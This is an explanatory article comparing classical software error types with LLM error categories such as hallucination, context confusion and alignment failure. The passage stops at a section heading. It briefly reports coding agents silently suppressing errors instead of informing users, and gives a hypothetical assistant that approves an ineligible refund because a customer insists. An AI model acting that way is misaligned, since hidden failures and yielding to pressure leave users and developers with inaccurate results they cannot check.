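# Kinds of error in large language model systems: hallucination, context confusion and alignment failure

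## What are syntax, logic and data errors, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and customer-service systems. An LLM system is the model together with the instructions, documents, tools, memory and code around it. Developers need names for the mistakes these systems make because different mistakes need different repairs.

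Programmers commonly sort errors into syntax errors, logic errors and data errors, often with runtime errors as a further class. These classes suit faulty code and faulty records better than they suit a fluent, grammatical paragraph that is false. Developers and researchers have adopted other terms for the wrong outputs of LLM systems, chiefly hallucination, context confusion and alignment failure.

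### Four errors in a refund program

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days. The Python program below applies that policy to a single order. The customer bought order A17 on 2 March 2026 and wants a refund on 1 April, which is day 30.

```python
from datetime import date

REFUND_DAYS = 30
purchases = {"A17": date(2026, 3, 2)}

def refund_allowed(order, today):
    days = (today - purchases[order]).days
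    return days <= REFUND_DAYS

if refund_allowed("A17", date(2026, 4, 1)):
    print("Refund approved")
else:
    print("Refund refused")
```

The program subtracts one date from the other, gets 30, compares that with the limit and prints "Refund approved", which is the right answer.

Deleting the colon at the end of the line that begins with `def` creates a syntax error, which means the text breaks the grammar of the language. Python's parser, which checks a file's structure before any of it runs, stops and prints a message that points to the line. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, the marked spot is not always the one that needs fixing, but here the programmer can quickly find the problem and put the colon back. Until then nothing runs, so no customer can receive a wrong answer.

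If a programmer restores the colon but misspells `REFUND_DAYS` as `REFUND_DAY` in the line that begins with `return`, the grammar is still valid, so the program starts. It computes the number of days, then halts with a `NameError` because no such name exists. This is a runtime error, which Python calls an exception. The interpreter detects it only on reaching the bad line, so the misspelling could go unnoticed for years if no customer asked for a refund. Correcting the spelling fixes it. Programmers can also write handlers that catch exceptions and let the program continue, but a careless handler that printed "Refund refused" whenever anything went wrong would replace a visible crash with a wrong answer that is harder to notice.

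Changing `<=` to `<` creates a logic error. The program runs without an error message but refuses the refund, because 30 is not less than 30. *What Is Debugging?*, an introductory text by Allen Downey on LibreTexts, calls this a semantic error because the program does exactly what its author mistakenly wrote. Python cannot detect it. Somebody has to compare the output with the policy, most efficiently by testing days 29, 30 and 31, and then work backwards from the wrong refusal to the character that caused it.

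The last change leaves the code as it was. A clerk swaps the day and month when entering the purchase date, so the record shows 3 February instead of 2 March. The program now counts 57 days and refuses. This is a data error, and reading the code would not reveal it, however carefully it was done. A validation check could reject a purchase date in the future, but 3 February is plausible. Finding the mistake requires comparing the record with something outside the program, such as the customer's receipt, and fixing it means correcting the record.

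Data errors are a less established category in the literature than syntax and logic errors. Downey lists only syntax, runtime and semantic errors. Dependability research, which examines when people can justifiably trust a computing system, has a similar category called the configuration fault. This is a wrongly set parameter, such as `REFUND_DAYS` set to 14.

### From fault to failure

In everyday speech, "error" can mean a misplaced character in a program, a wrong value inside the machine or a wrong answer on the screen. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses a separate term for each. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Under these definitions,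 what programmers call a "syntax error" is a fault.

The logic error in the refund program illustrates the chain. The fault is the character `<`, which should be `<=`. It stays dormant for requests on day 12 or day 45, where both operators give the same result. A request on day 30 activates it, and the function returns `False` instead of `True`. That wrong value is the error, and it becomes a failure when the program prints "Refund refused" to the customer. If a member of staff reviewed every refusal and overruled this one, the error would not reach the customer or become a failure. The failure of one component can also act as a fault for the next. An accounting program that received the refusal would correctly follow its own rules and close the order.

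Where the chain begins depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the purchase records are part of the system, the clerk's slip is the fault and the swapped date is an error in the system's stored state. If the records belong to a separate supplier, the swapped date is an external fault.

Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by whether anything signals them. The misspelled name causes a failure that comes with a warning, while the wrong refusal looks exactly like a correct one. They also classify faults by whether engineers can reproduce them. Engineers can reproduce a solid fault at will, as with `<` on day 30, while an elusive fault appears only under complicated conditions that are hard to recreate. They report that most of the faults left in large and complex software are elusive.

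### Specifications and oracles

Calling an output wrong requires some account of what would have been right. A specification describes what a system should do. Here it is "refunds within 30 days", which leaves a good deal open, including when the 30 days begin. If the shop meant 30 days from delivery and the program counts from purchase, a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive may be wrongly refused a refund even though the code follows the written policy. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault. They define failure by what the system is for, rather than by what its specification contains, so they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may need human judgment to identify.

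A specification does not check anything by itself. Testers call the procedure that decides whether a given behaviour is correct an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey the ways of getting one:

- A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal description, for instance a rule that approves a request exactly when the day count is between 0 and 30.
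- A derived oracle comes from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or a relation that must hold between outputs. If the shop refuses a request on one day, it must also refuse the same request a day later. A tester can check that without knowing the right answer for either day.
- An implicit oracle looks for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.
- Where none of these is adequate, a person looks at the output and decides.

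They define an oracle as a function D that takes a record of what testers did to a system and how it responded, and returns true or false. They also imagine an oracle G, the ground truth, which always returns the right verdict but which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For the refund program, the oracle "it did not crash" is complete because correct runs never crash, but unsound because it accepts the wrong refusal. An oracle may also be probabilistic and return a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

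The four errors differ greatly in what an oracle needs to detect them. Python reports the missing colon and the misspelled name. Detecting the wrong comparison requires the policy, and detecting the swapped date requires both the policy and a trustworthy record of the purchase.

### Classes that point to a repair

The best-known argument about what makes an error classification useful came from IBM. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) proposed that a defect's class should point to the part of the development process that needs attention. It used eight types: function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. The programmer who fixes a defect chooses its type based on the fix. For example, a defect is a function defect if fixing it requires a formal design change, and a checking defect if the fix adds missing data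 validation. IBM's researchers preferred this to asking programmers where a defect had come from, which they thought collected opinions rather than measurements.

Each defect type is associated with a stage of development. A function defect indicates a problem in high-level design, even if testers find it months later, and a timing defect indicates a problem in low-level design. In one pilot, researchers studied a component from a project they already knew had gone badly. In the last period, roughly the stage of system testing, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to nearly half of the total. The sensible response was to review the design again rather than test more. Because the researchers chose the project in hindsight, the pilot shows that the pattern could be detected, but not whether managers would have acted on it in time.

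In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) trace a long line of software engineering error taxonomies back to this scheme, and include recent classifications of language-model errors in that line. It is fair to hold the newer categories to IBM's standard, which is that knowing an error's class should tell somebody what to fix.

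### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. A long word such as "refundable" might become two tokens, "refund" and "able". The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

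For example, a shop's support assistant might have written "You can return the item within" so far. The middle column of the table shows an invented but typical distribution for the next token, simplified so that only four tokens have appreciable probability.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
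| 60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and at temperature zero, by convention, the system always takes the leader. At temperature 1 this assistant would give a number other than 30 in about 40 of every 100 replies, with nothing changed in the code, the policy or the question.

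The chosen token joins the sequence, and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. A 200-token answer takes 200 steps. Each draw affects all the later ones. Once "14" is in the sentence, a likely continuation is "days, so your request on day 30 comes too late". No step looks up the shop's policy. The policy affects the answer only through the probabilities, either because its text is in the model's input or because training left some trace of it.

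The context is the text available to the model when it generates a reply, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its own output. In a typical application, the context begins with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, such as "Refunds are possible within 30 days of purchase". The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order, along with any documents or tool results the application has fetched. Special tokens mark where each part begins and ends, but the model processes everything as one sequence. By default, the model retains nothing between replies, so the application resends the conversation each time. If the application cuts old messages to save space, their content is no longer available to the model unless a summary or a separate memory store restores it.

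The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.60 gives a penalty of about 0.51, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3.00. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. The trained model continues text the way its training text tends to continue, so it is not yet a useful assistant. It might follow a customer's question with three more questions, as a web page of frequently asked questions would.

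Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, from a second model that imitates those preferences, or from automatic checks such as whether generated code passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out their working before the final answer. This working consists of tokens like any other output and can contain mistakes. Rahmanian and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 generated class diagrams from written requirements, the most frequent errors were mismatches between the working and the finished diagram code.

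### What the three newer terms name

Suppose the shop replaces the refund program with an assistant built on such a model. Three terms are meant to distinguish kinds of error it might make. A hallucination is a claim that is false or that the stated reference does not support, as when the assistant tells a customer about a 60-day holiday extension that the shop never offered. Context confusion is an error that arises because the model lost, misread or wrongly weighted information in the conversation, as when the customer corrects the purchase date and the assistant keeps counting from the old one. An alignment failure is an output that departs from what the user or developer intended, although the model could have produced the intended one, as when the assistant correctly works out that a request falls on day 45 but approves it because the customer is insistent.

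## Why do the classical categories fit generated text so badly?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how long the refund period lasts, and the assistant replies, "You can get a refund within 60 days." The shop's limit is still 30 days, as the system prompt correctly states. The reply is a failure, because a customer who relies on it may send an item back on day 45 and get no money. It is much harder to say which of the programmer's error types it belongs to.

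### Filing one wrong reply

The error is not a syntax error, because the sentence is grammatical whether it says 60 or 30. Even a garbled reply would not be a syntax error in the programmer's sense, because a chat application displays whatever text the model returns. It is not a runtime error either. The model computed its distributions, the system drew its tokens, the application displayed the result, and the server logged a successful request.

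A logic error is a closer match, because the system ran normally and gave a wrong answer. But a logic error is a mistake that somebody wrote into the program, and a programmer can trace the wrong answer to the faulty code. Here, nobody wrote an instruction to say 60, and the sampling code worked as intended. In the invented distribution for this assistant, the token "60" had a probability of 0.10 at temperature 1, calculated from billions of parameters and the whole context. An engineer could retrain the model to make "60" less likely at that point, but the same parameters help produce the answers about delivery times and damaged parcels, so those answers might change too.

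A data error requires a wrong record, but the prompt here is correct. The training text may include thousands of shop policies, some with 60-day limits, and each may be true of the shop that published it. A model can produce false statements even from accurate training text, so there may be no wrong record to correct.

The same sentence could also have an entirely classical cause, which a customer reading it could not detect.

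| What the developer finds | Classical type | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk typed 60 instead of 30 in the system prompt | Data error | Correct the prompt |
| The application loads last year's policy file, which had a 60-day limit | Logic error | Correct the code that selects the file |
| The prompt and the code are right, and the system drew "60" from the model's distribution | None | Reword the prompt, lower the temperature, change the model or add a check on the output |

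In the first two cases, the error's type identifies one location and one repair, which is what IBM's researchers wanted from a defect classification. The last case has several possible repairs, most of which make the wrong reply less common but don't rule it out.

The more general terms "fault" and "failure" fit generated text better than the list of types. The model's wrong sentence is a component failure, which acts as a fault for the rest of the application. A developer can then ask why nothing compared the number with the policy before the customer saw it. Answering that question can help with a repair, but the terms don't classify the model's own mistake.

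Misinformation researchers have made a similar case for new categories. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact in February 2025. Shao argues that such errors need their own framework because they come from probabilistic systems that have no understanding of accuracy and no intention to deceive. The bee story is a less clear example than the 60-day reply, though, because the summary cited a satirical page. False text entered the system from outside, and a developer could reasonably call that a data error. But ordinary data validation tests formats and ranges, so it would not identify the story as a joke.

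### Incomplete specifications and unreliable judges

The 60-day reply is easy to judge because the policy contains a number. Most replies have no such specification. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken on day 40, a good answer might offer a repair or ask for a photograph, and either could be worded in many ways. The shop cannot list every acceptable answer in advance and would have trouble listing every unacceptable one.

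Each kind of oracle that Barr and colleagues describe covers part of the problem. A specified oracle could flag any refund period other than 30 days, but it would have nothing to check in a reply that gives bad advice without a number. A derived oracle could compare the answers to two wordings of the same question, but both answers might be wrong in the same way. The implicit oracle "it did not crash" would accept almost everything. A person has to judge the remaining replies, and recent experiments suggest that style affects those judgments.

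According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users did not necessarily ignore accuracy, since correct answers may have raised the curt system's rating about as much as fluent language raised the other's. Customer ratings could still mislead a shop about its assistant, because a fluent assistant that invented refund periods could score as well as a blunt one that got them right.

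A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found a similar effect, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less users held to the common assumption that machines lack intuition and subjective judgment, and the more they trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools helped users become more sceptical. These users were unsound oracles for wrong information, though a crash or a syntax error would have alerted them however conversational the chatbot was.

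### Failure as a rate

With `<` in place of `<=`, the refund program fails on day 30 every time. One test on that day exposes the mistake, and one test after the repair confirms that day 30 works. But at temperature 1, the assistant gives the 60-day answer in only about one reply in ten, so a tester who asks once has about a 90% chance of not seeing it.

If p is the probability of a failure on each run and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is

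(1 − p)ⁿ

At temperature 0.5 the same assistant produces "60" about 2% of the time, so a tester would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the true failure rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of 100 passes in a row. A tester who sees no failures can therefore report that the rate is probably below some figure, but not that the fault has gone.

Small rates add up when a task has many steps. Suppose an assistant handles a complicated return in 20 steps, such as finding the order, reading the policy and booking a courier, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the whole task fails when any one of them fails, the probability of success is

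0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The assistant would complete about 36% of returns correctly. The probability that it has made no errors falls below one half at the fourteenth step. To complete 90% of 20-step returns correctly, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Both assumptions affect the result. Failures may cluster in difficult cases, and then the average per-step rate underestimates how often the whole task succeeds. If half of all returns were easy, with a 100% success rate per step, and the other half were hard, with a 90% rate, the average would still be 95%. But the assistant would complete all the easy returns and about 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. The assistant might also recover from mistakes. A check that found and repaired four out of five failed steps would cut the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% and raise success over 20 steps to about 82%. Such a check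 needs an oracle for each step, which is easier to build for a courier booking than for a paragraph of advice.

Ordinary software also fails intermittently, for example when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. But such a failure usually comes from a defect in the code, which a programmer can remove once they find it. The assistant's 10%, by contrast, comes from normal sampling.

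### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

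The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Python evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1, but it evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros.

Thinking Machines found that replies vary mainly because of batch size. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a user can neither see nor control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their share of the additions in an unpredictable order. Thinking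 Machines rejected this as the main explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time.

Hardware has the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors, or the batch size, can significantly change a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the working that follows and the final answer.

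Outputs can vary without being wrong. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were right, because Queens is part of New York City. Rounding also would not normally make the assistant say "60" at temperature zero, because the differences it causes are too small to close the gap between probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. Rounding can cause an error when a right and a wrong token are almost equally probable.

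Engineers can also remove this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation in SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The implementation also lets developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so they can repeat a reply exactly even above temperature zero.

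These tools help with debugging because they let engineers reproduce failures they otherwise could not, but they do not make the reply correct. They also guarantee repetition only for identical input, and customers word the same question differently. One may ask "What is your refund period?" and another "How long have I got to send this back?" In the refund program, a tester can read the comparison and conclude that day 31 and day 300 will have the same result. The model has no comparable line from which a tester could conclude that two wordings will have the same result, so failure across the whole range of customers' questions still has to be described as a rate.

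### Outputs that a machine can check

The misfit is much smaller when the model's output goes to another program instead of a person. An LLM system often acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding code carries out. To refund order A17, the assistant might produce this text in JSON, a common format for exchanging data:

```json
{"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A17", "amount": 40}
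```

If the closing brace is missing, the JSON parser rejects the text, which is a syntax error in the full programmer's sense. If the model writes `refund_issue`, a tool that does not exist, the application cannot carry out the call, much as the misspelled name stopped the refund program. If the amount is `"forty"`, a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, can catch the mistake before any money moves. In all these cases the oracle is automatic and the error message shows what to correct.

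Developers can prevent some of these errors with constrained decoding, in which the system sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and samples from the rest. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists constrained decoding among the main methods for reducing hallucination. But it controls only the form of the output, and even the form can be wrong if a reply reaches its length limit before the closing brace. A call that refunds order A71 instead of A17 can satisfy both the parser and the schema. To detect the wrong order number, the application has to compare the call with the customer's request.

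### Errors in generated code

The case for keeping the classical types is strongest for generated programs. Gao and colleagues point out that people interpret natural language, whereas a machine must be able to parse and execute code without ambiguity. A compiler or interpreter therefore acts as an oracle for part of what the model wrote.

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about using LLMs, responds to a common complaint from developers that models invent methods or whole software libraries. Willison argues that an invented method produces an error as soon as the code runs, so the developer can fix it or give the error message back to the model. Some coding agents, which are LLM systems that write and run code in a loop, do this automatically. A false statement in prose has no such test, so the reader has to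 read critically and have some skill at checking facts. In Willison's view, the real danger in code is a mistake that the compiler or interpreter does not report.

In the refund program, a model might write `today.days_since(purchases[order])`. Python's dates have no such method, so the program would stop at the first request. But if the model wrote `<` instead of `<=`, no error message would appear. Willison recommends running the code by hand and testing its behaviour, because clear names, tidy structure and convincing comments can give a false sense of security.

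The argument is convincing for code that somebody runs, but it has limits. An invented method in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for a long time, like the misspelled name in the refund program. An invented library name may also match a real library, either by coincidence or because an attacker has published something under that name, and then no missing-library error appears.

The way coding agents handle errors also limits how well the classical categories fit. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. They found that the tools favoured runnable code over correct code and repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user about them.

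In one of their examples, a journal application has a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. When the request fails, the code the agent wrote catches the error and records it in the developer console, a diagnostic panel that most users never open, while the screen continues to show "Generating…". This is another case of the careless exception handler, and it weakens Willison's argument because the interpreter's error never reaches the person who could act on it. Such silent failures can be even harder to trace in a deployed agent.

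Most of the other patterns also fit a familiar type. In one example, a shop takes 10% off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40, but the agent makes an ordinary logic error and takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A customer with a $50 jacket and a $20 scarf pays $65 instead of $63, and a customer with two $25 shirts pays $50 instead of $45. In another example, a database holds two identifiers for the same support ticket, and the agent passes the wrong one to the function that updates it. This is also a logic error, though it may not look like one, because the stored records are correct and the code uses them wrongly. Repeated code fits least well, because two copies of the same function may both work until somebody changes only one of them.

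DAPLab tested the November 2025 versions of the tools and recorded which patterns appeared with each. It did not report the share of failures in each pattern or compare the tools with human programmers working on the same applications. The results support the claim that agents produce these errors, but not that agents produce more of them than people do.

Calling all such mistakes hallucinations would lose useful information. Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 studies, apply the term to code that is syntactically correct but semantically incorrect, impossible to execute or inconsistent with what the user wanted. That definition would cover the wrong comparison, the invented method and the misplaced discount, although each needs a different repair. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations are difficult to separate from ordinary mistakes, and suggest that only hallucinations involve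 confident generation without foundation. That criterion depends on how the model came to write the code, so someone who has only the faulty line cannot apply it.

### Do human and machine coding errors differ in kind?

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that faulty code from a person and from a model can look alike and still differ fundamentally, because different mechanisms produced it. Programmers make mistakes because of fatigue, limited working memory, mistaken beliefs and deadline pressure, while a model makes them by continuing statistical patterns from its training data. Chacón Sartori describes the model's way of working with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which means performing a complex task without understanding why the method works.

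The distinction has its clearest practical use in security. A model may reproduce an insecure pattern because it is common in public code, or miss a type of attack that its training data barely covered. A programmer may never have learned about the attack, or may know about it and skip the protection to meet a deadline. People can also plant a vulnerability deliberately. Chacón Sartori argues that a model has no such intention, although somebody could poison its training data to get the same result. These causes call for different precautions, such as auditing a model's training data or training and supervising staff.

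The argument gives weaker support for abandoning the classical types. In one hypothetical example, a script that prepares training data replaces every `cout`, the usual output command in C++, with Python's `print`. A model trained on the result would keep writing faulty C++. But this data error has a traceable cause, and developers could fix it by correcting the script and retraining the model. Another example is a program that assigns tasks to several workers at once. Models readily produce the standard locks that stop workers from interfering with each other, but they often leave the task list inconsistent when an assignment fails. Human programmers find such code difficult too, and IBM's scheme already had a separate type for timing defects in 1992. Chacón Sartori concedes that the comparison is with an "idealized" human ability to reason about causes.

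The two origins are also less separate than the theory requires. Models learn from code that people wrote, so an insecure pattern in a model's output may have started as a programmer's mistake. Chacón Sartori contrasts people, who can recognise a mistake and reflect on it, with models, whose corrections depend on criteria that somebody else has set. The difference is smaller for agents that run their own code and respond to error messages, although their early mistakes can persist through later attempts. Programmers also rely heavily on compilers, tests and colleagues to find mistakes they have missed.

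The origin of a defect often makes no difference to the repair. The fix for `<` is `<=` whether a person or a model wrote it, so IBM's scheme would put the defect in the same class. Origin is more useful to a reviewer deciding where to look. Human carelessness sometimes shows in vague names or missing comments. Generated code usually looks polished whether or not it works, so the reviewer has more reason to ignore its appearance and test what happens on day 30.

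## What counts as a hallucination?

Gao and colleagues' definition of hallucination in code covers almost any program that fails to do what the user wanted. Researchers disagree even more about ordinary prose. Some use the word for a statement that conflicts with a document in the prompt, and others for any false statement about the world. Still others reserve it for statements without a basis in the training data, or for errors that the model presents with confidence. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has actually reduced. The answer depends mainly on the reference, which is the source used to check the output.

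### Errors against a source text

According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" entered language processing through machine translation. In 2019, Katherine Lee and colleagues made small changes to input sentences and found that the system sometimes produced a translation unrelated to the original. They called such translations hallucinations. A translation always has a source text, so a judge can identify a hallucination by comparing the two texts, without any knowledge of the world.

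Summarisation researchers then adopted a similar idea. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that summarise a news article in new words. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. An intrinsic hallucination distorted information from the article, while an extrinsic one added information that a reader could not directly infer from it. More than 70% of single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually wrong, so a small share were true. These percentages are only of historical interest because the systems are much older than today's models.

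Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, applied the same pair of terms to other kinds of text generation. In one of their examples, the source gives 2019 as the year the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the summary gives 2021. The wrong year is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues accept that a true addition can make a summary more informative, but note that most researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

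If the shop's assistant is summarising the policy "Refunds are possible within 30 days of purchase", writing "within 60 days" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the policy. Adding that the money reaches the customer's bank in two days is an extrinsic hallucination, even if true, because this is not in the policy. Judging a summary by its source is sensible, since readers want to know what is in the document.

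### Errors about the world

Definitions of hallucination based on a source text are hard to apply to chatbots, which often answer questions without one. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes how usage changed as a result. An earlier study had found that models such as ChatGPT rarely produced intrinsic hallucinations and more often produced extrinsic ones, so researchers working on LLMs concentrated on the extrinsic kind. They also narrowed the term to false statements and unverifiable inventions, excluding the true additions that Maynez and colleagues had counted.

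A widely cited 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues then proposed a new pair of categories, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes both with examples. A factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts. It may contradict a known fact, as when a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or it may be a fabrication, as when a model reports that someone named Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the output's own logic. For example, a model departs from instructions when it comments on a passage it was asked to translate into Arabic, and it makes a logical error when it gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5.

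The boundaries between these categories are not very firm. The Sarah Collins story counts as a fabrication, a claim that nobody can verify, but it also contradicts the known fact that no person has been to Mars. The arithmetic mistake could equally be a factual error. More importantly, faithfulness now includes following instructions, which earlier work on translation and summaries had not treated as part of hallucination.

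### Training data as the reference

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to merging false statements about the world with hallucination. (Ziwei Ji was also the lead author of the 2022 survey.) Judging factuality requires a source of truth outside the model, which may be hard to find or controversial. They want the reference for hallucination to be material that the model has had access to, either in training or in its input. They keep the old terms but redefine them:

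- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input context.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input context neither supports nor refutes it.
- A factual error is a separate problem, which may or may not accompany a hallucination.

Their examples are questions asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. This answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If the model answers "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. In the third example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris"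 is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The practical argument for separating the two problems is that they need different repairs. Training a model to decline when it lacks information would prevent the Cape Town answer but would not teach the model about Paris. Giving the model a current news article would correct the Tokyo answer. The separation comes close to IBM's standard for a defect class, because the label helps a developer choose what to change.

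The definition is hard to apply because outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. In two of their tasks, the model writes short answers or long articles based on Wikipedia pages. Another tests whether the model declines to describe invented things, such as a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt these tasks in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, but they call the Wikipedia assumption an approximation, and an imperfect one for long answers.

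The definition also excludes some serious errors. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. By this definition, a model that repeats a medical myth from a web forum in its training data is not hallucinating, even if a patient relies on the answer.

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also acquired incompatible meanings, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. The review *Text Generation* (2024) classes contradictions of the training data as intrinsic hallucinations, whereas Bang and colleagues class them as extrinsic. Bang and colleagues also let "intrinsic" cover statements that the input merely fails to support, which Maynez and colleagues would have called extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) uses the training-data sense of "extrinsic" and credits it to the survey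 by Ji and colleagues, although that survey defined the term relative to the source text.

### One answer under several schemes

Hajji and colleagues give an example that shows how the main schemes differ. The context contains the sentence "Google was founded in 2001", but the model answers 1998, which is the correct year. The table shows how each scheme would label that answer and how it would label the answer 2001.

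| Scheme | Model answers 1998 | Model answers 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Source text as reference (Maynez and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) | Intrinsic hallucination | No hallucination |
| Factuality and faithfulness (Huang and colleagues) | Faithfulness hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| Input and training data as reference (Bang and colleagues) | Intrinsic hallucination, factually correct | Factual error, no hallucination |
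| Any false statement about the world | No hallucination | Hallucination |

Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, answering with either year alone counts as a hallucination. To avoid one, the model would have to point out the conflict, for instance by answering that the document gives 2001 but the actual year was 1998.

Hajji and colleagues use the example to criticise the division into factuality and faithfulness because they think it counts any factually correct answer as faithful. But as Alansari and Luqman describe the division, disagreement with the context is a faithfulness error in its own right. The criticism does apply to a benchmark that checks only whether the answer is true, which would mark 1998 as correct, while a faithfulness benchmark would mark it as wrong. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that comparing performance across existing benchmarks partly means comparing definitions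 instead of methods.

### A definition that names its reference

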